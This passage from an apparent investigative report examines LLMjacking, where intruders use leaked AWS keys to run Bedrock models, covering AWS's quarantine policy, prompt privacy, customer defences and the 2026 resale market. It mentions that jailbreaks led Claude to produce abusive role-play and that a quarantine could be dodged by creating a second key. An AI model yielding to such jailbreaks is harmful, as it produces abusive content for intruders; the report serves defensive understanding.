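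According to Clark's (2024) Sysdig article, *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, AWS added about 29 actions to the list on 2 October, the day before Permiso published. Five of them concern Bedrock. Two are the ordinary ways to send a prompt and get the reply, either in one block or as a stream. Another submits prompts in batches, and the remaining two accept a model's terms and request access to it. Visitors using the bait key had tried all of these except the batch function. The change also applied to keys already under the updated versions of the policy, because AWS checks the policy's current text on every request.

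Under the new rules, a legitimate customer's chatbot stops working if AWS flags the key it runs on. For most customers that is probably better than an unlimited bill, but it may explain why AWS had been slow to include Bedrock in the rules.

The change looks like a wider revision that publication of Permiso's and Krebs's findings may have sped up. Most of the 29 actions concern other services that intruders use for cryptocurrency mining and spam. AWS had held the full logs since 21 August and made the change the day before the story came out. It had also created a new version of the quarantine policy on 21 August, the day it met Permiso, but did not add the Bedrock actions until October, about five months after Sysdig publicly described LLMjacking in May.

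If the October rules had been in force on 1 August, AWS would have refused every ordinary prompt sent with the bait key from that day on. This would have prevented the surge on Permiso's account and most of the $3,500 bill. An intruder could have avoided the block by using the key to create a second one before the quarantine, but Permiso does not report that this happened. The rules would have made no difference between 25 June and 1 August, because AWS had not yet quarantined the key. To block prompts during those weeks, AWS would have had to attach the quarantine policy when it first found the key.

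An operator with a pool of stolen keys can switch to the next one, so the people chatting might hardly have noticed the change. For the same reason, it does more to spare account holders the cost than to reduce abusive role-play.

### Which keys the quarantine reaches

As Clark points out, the policy protects only keys that AWS suspects have been compromised. AWS can easily find a key in a public GitHub file, but one taken from a hacked web server, as in Sysdig's first case, may go unnoticed until the thief does something unusual with it.

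AWS also seems to miss, or leave unrestricted, many keys that are public. Truffle Security found the quarantine policy on 929 of 7,590 working user keys, or 12%. The real share could be higher, because the researchers could read the attached policies of only 1,157 of these users. About one in six of the 64,024 leaked keys that Truffle Security had collected since 2022 was a root key, which has complete control of an account. A quarantine policy can't restrict a root key, so AWS would have to restrict the account itself, as it did with Permiso's on 6 August.

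AWS last edited the policy in March 2026, and it still lists the five Bedrock actions. One of them no longer has any effect, because AWS has abolished the access request it used to block. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, the ban on ordinary invocations also blocks Converse, another Bedrock function for chatting with models, although the policy doesn't name it. But the policy lists actions individually, so AWS has to update it as its services change.

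The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant, thinks the quarantine lets an intruder do far too much damage in AWS services other than Bedrock. His criticism is based on the published policy, not on a demonstrated attack.

LLMjacking on AWS has continued. In September 2026, *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) reported research by FortiGuard Labs on intruders who used an administrator's leaked key to subscribe to models and run up charges. One case isn't enough to tell whether the abuse has become rarer.

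### Anthropic's part

Permiso contacted Anthropic on 15 August, met several of its staff the same day and handed over the logs. Anthropic confirmed on 3 September that it already knew about the jailbreaks and that its engineers were working on fixes. Permiso thanked the company for its quick response.

Anthropic deserves only partial credit for knowing the techniques, since they still worked on Claude in August. Permiso doesn't report retrying the jailbreaks afterwards, so its account doesn't show whether the fixes worked. AWS's security team found that the jailbreaks were not specific to the version of Claude on Bedrock. The failure to refuse therefore lay with the model, though AWS was responsible for failing to stop a flagged key from reaching it.

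Anthropic responded publicly in mostly general terms, calling jailbreaks "an industry-wide concern" and saying it was developing new ways to resist them. It was more specific about child safety, telling KrebsOnSecurity that it uses advice from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on the signs of grooming, meaning an adult's attempts to win a child's trust to abuse them. Anthropic said it applies this advice to its usage rules, model training and testing, and classifiers, which are programs that sort text and can flag harmful material.

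This work overlaps only partly with what Permiso found. Someone grooming a child and someone writing an abuse story with a chatbot leave different signs, and a system good at spotting one may miss the other. Safety training is part of the model, so it still applies on Bedrock, but newer improvements are missing from older versions, which an intruder can choose for as long as AWS offers them. Monitoring of Anthropic's own service would not have covered the bait key's traffic, which went through AWS.

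### Who can see the prompts

Staff at AWS and Anthropic probably could not read the prompts and replies during the surge. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood in August 2024, described an automated system with no human review. AWS could run classifiers over the text to look for harmful content, and could share anonymised statistics with the companies whose models it hosted, but it did not store the text or pass it on.

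The same page described a separate check for child sexual abuse material in images that customers uploaded. AWS could block such an image and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. The check did not cover written role-play. AWS's general classifiers might have caught some of it, but Permiso links the intervention of 6 August to the compromised key and the misuse of Bedrock, and does not mention AWS detecting what the prompts contained.

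Anthropic had even less information. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each provider's models in accounts that the provider can't access. AWS's *Security*, part of the documentation for one of its AI tools, adds that providers can't access prompts or Bedrock's service logs. So Anthropic could read these conversations only because Permiso had recorded and shared them.

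This arrangement makes sense because companies send confidential material through Bedrock, and many would not want AWS or Anthropic staff to read it. However, the same privacy also applies to people using stolen keys.

The rules were very different for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which arrived on Bedrock on 9 June 2026. Customers could use these models only if they agreed to share their prompts and the replies with Anthropic. The text would be kept for 30 days and open to human review, according to Securosis (2026), a security research firm that criticised the terms. On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models for all users, citing a US export control directive, InfoQ (2026) reported.

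AWS no longer shares prompts with model providers. Under its *Data retention* terms, AWS keeps prompts and replies from Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access but does not receive the text. Accounts must opt in to use these models, though some eligible customers can get an exemption from the storage. Nothing changed for earlier Claude models. The review gives AWS a way to discover role-play like that on the bait key if it runs on a Fable model, so intruders who want secrecy have a reason to choose an older one.

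AWS has also widened its check for child abuse images to cover those that models produce as well as those that customers upload, and it may store and review anything flagged. In its transparency report for 2024, Amazon says that Bedrock detects "known" material, which usually means images investigators have already identified. Neither that report nor AWS's description of the check says that it covers written text.

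AWS holds customers responsible for whatever their accounts generate. If it detects a violation, it may email the account's owner to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend the account if the owner doesn't reply. In an LLMjacking case, the email would go to the victim, who may not yet know about the intrusion.

### Easier access since October 2025

AWS also removed an obstacle for intruders, even as it made leaked keys less useful to them. On 15 October 2025, it announced that Bedrock models would be enabled by default in all its commercial regions. The first request to a third-party model now starts the subscription automatically if the account has the necessary permissions.

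Customers must still submit the one-time form to use Claude, except through one newer route into Bedrock, but AWS now grants access as soon as they do. In a company with many AWS accounts, one form submitted from the main account covers all the others, so a thief who gets into a forgotten test account may not need to submit one.

AWS argues that Bedrock now works like its other services, where permissions control who can do what, and that existing bans on models stay in force. The change suits companies that manage their permissions carefully, but it is worse for those that have never thought about Bedrock, because the models used to be off in their accounts and most are now on. Defenders have also lost a warning sign, because requesting access used to leave an entry in CloudTrail before the expensive activity began.

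### What customers can do

Following AWS's main advice, to replace long-term keys with temporary credentials, would probably have prevented the surge. Strangers tried the bait key within minutes, so they might have used a temporary credential too, but it would have expired long before August. Temporary credentials help less against an intruder on a server, who may be able to collect new ones for as long as the break-in lasts.

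Despite this advice, AWS has since introduced another long-lived key, made for Bedrock, to help customers get started quickly. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* calls it an unexpected addition, given how often such credentials cause security incidents. The new key works only with Bedrock, so a thief can't use it to start servers or send spam, but it is enough for LLMjacking.

A customer who has to keep a long-term key can set a rule that accepts requests only from the company's own internet addresses, which would have stopped prompts like those sent with the bait key. A company that doesn't use Bedrock can block all model calls in its accounts. This would have protected it even if nobody noticed the leak.

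Invocation logging did not stop the operator who used the bait key, though Ian Ahl of Permiso told KrebsOnSecurity that it deters at least some intruders. CloudTrail gives better early warning, but only if somebody reads its logs or sets up an alert. AWS also sells GuardDuty, which looks for suspicious activity in an account.

A billing alarm would not have gone off for most of June and July, when the intruders were mostly testing. Once the surge began, charges averaged $100 an hour ($3,500 over 35 hours), so an alarm set at $100 would have gone off after about an hour, plus the time AWS took to process the charges. The owner would still have had to see the alert and cancel the key.

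Few owners of leaked keys have a budget alert. Truffle Security could check the budgets of 2,754 accounts, and 262 of them (9.5%) had one. The median limit was $8, which the bait key's users would have spent in about five minutes. Many of these accounts are abandoned experiments whose owners expect no bill and may not be watching the email address where AWS would send the alert.

### The trade in 2026

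The most recent large study of LLMjacking came out in November 2026 from Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant had investigated several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 a day in some cases, and that some organisations were charged a total of $1 million before anyone revoked the intruders' access. The highest daily charges were more than double Sysdig's worst case of $46,080 a day, which had looked high beside Permiso's bill in 2024.

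The researchers linked one intruder to the service that sells unlimited use for around $60 a month. Tredger reports that this intruder made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is over a thousand calls a minute, compared with about 36 on Permiso's account. If those calls produced the whole bill, each cost about $2, about forty times as much as a message on the bait key. Role-play chat would be unlikely at that price, and long programming or research tasks on expensive models would fit better, though neither press account describes what the buyers were doing.

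At $60 a month, the service would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in as much as this one victim lost. Google's researchers believe it depends on stolen keys. They also say that some groups break into accounts while others, known as "LLM mixers", pool and resell the stolen access.

These figures come from companies that called in Mandiant. Such companies are likely to be large and badly hit, so the figures are a poor guide to what a typical victim is charged. Google also sells cloud security and, like Permiso and Sysdig, benefits from alarming numbers. Still, Mandiant observed these charges rather than calculating them from price lists, and together with the organised resale market they are good evidence that the trade has grown since 2024.

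The published totals can't be used to judge whether AWS's change to its quarantine policy worked, because the research covers stolen access to several kinds of service and the totals don't separate AWS from its competitors or flagged keys from unflagged ones. A better measure would be the number of prompts AWS has refused from quarantined keys since October 2024, compared with the number it has accepted from keys it later found to be stolen.
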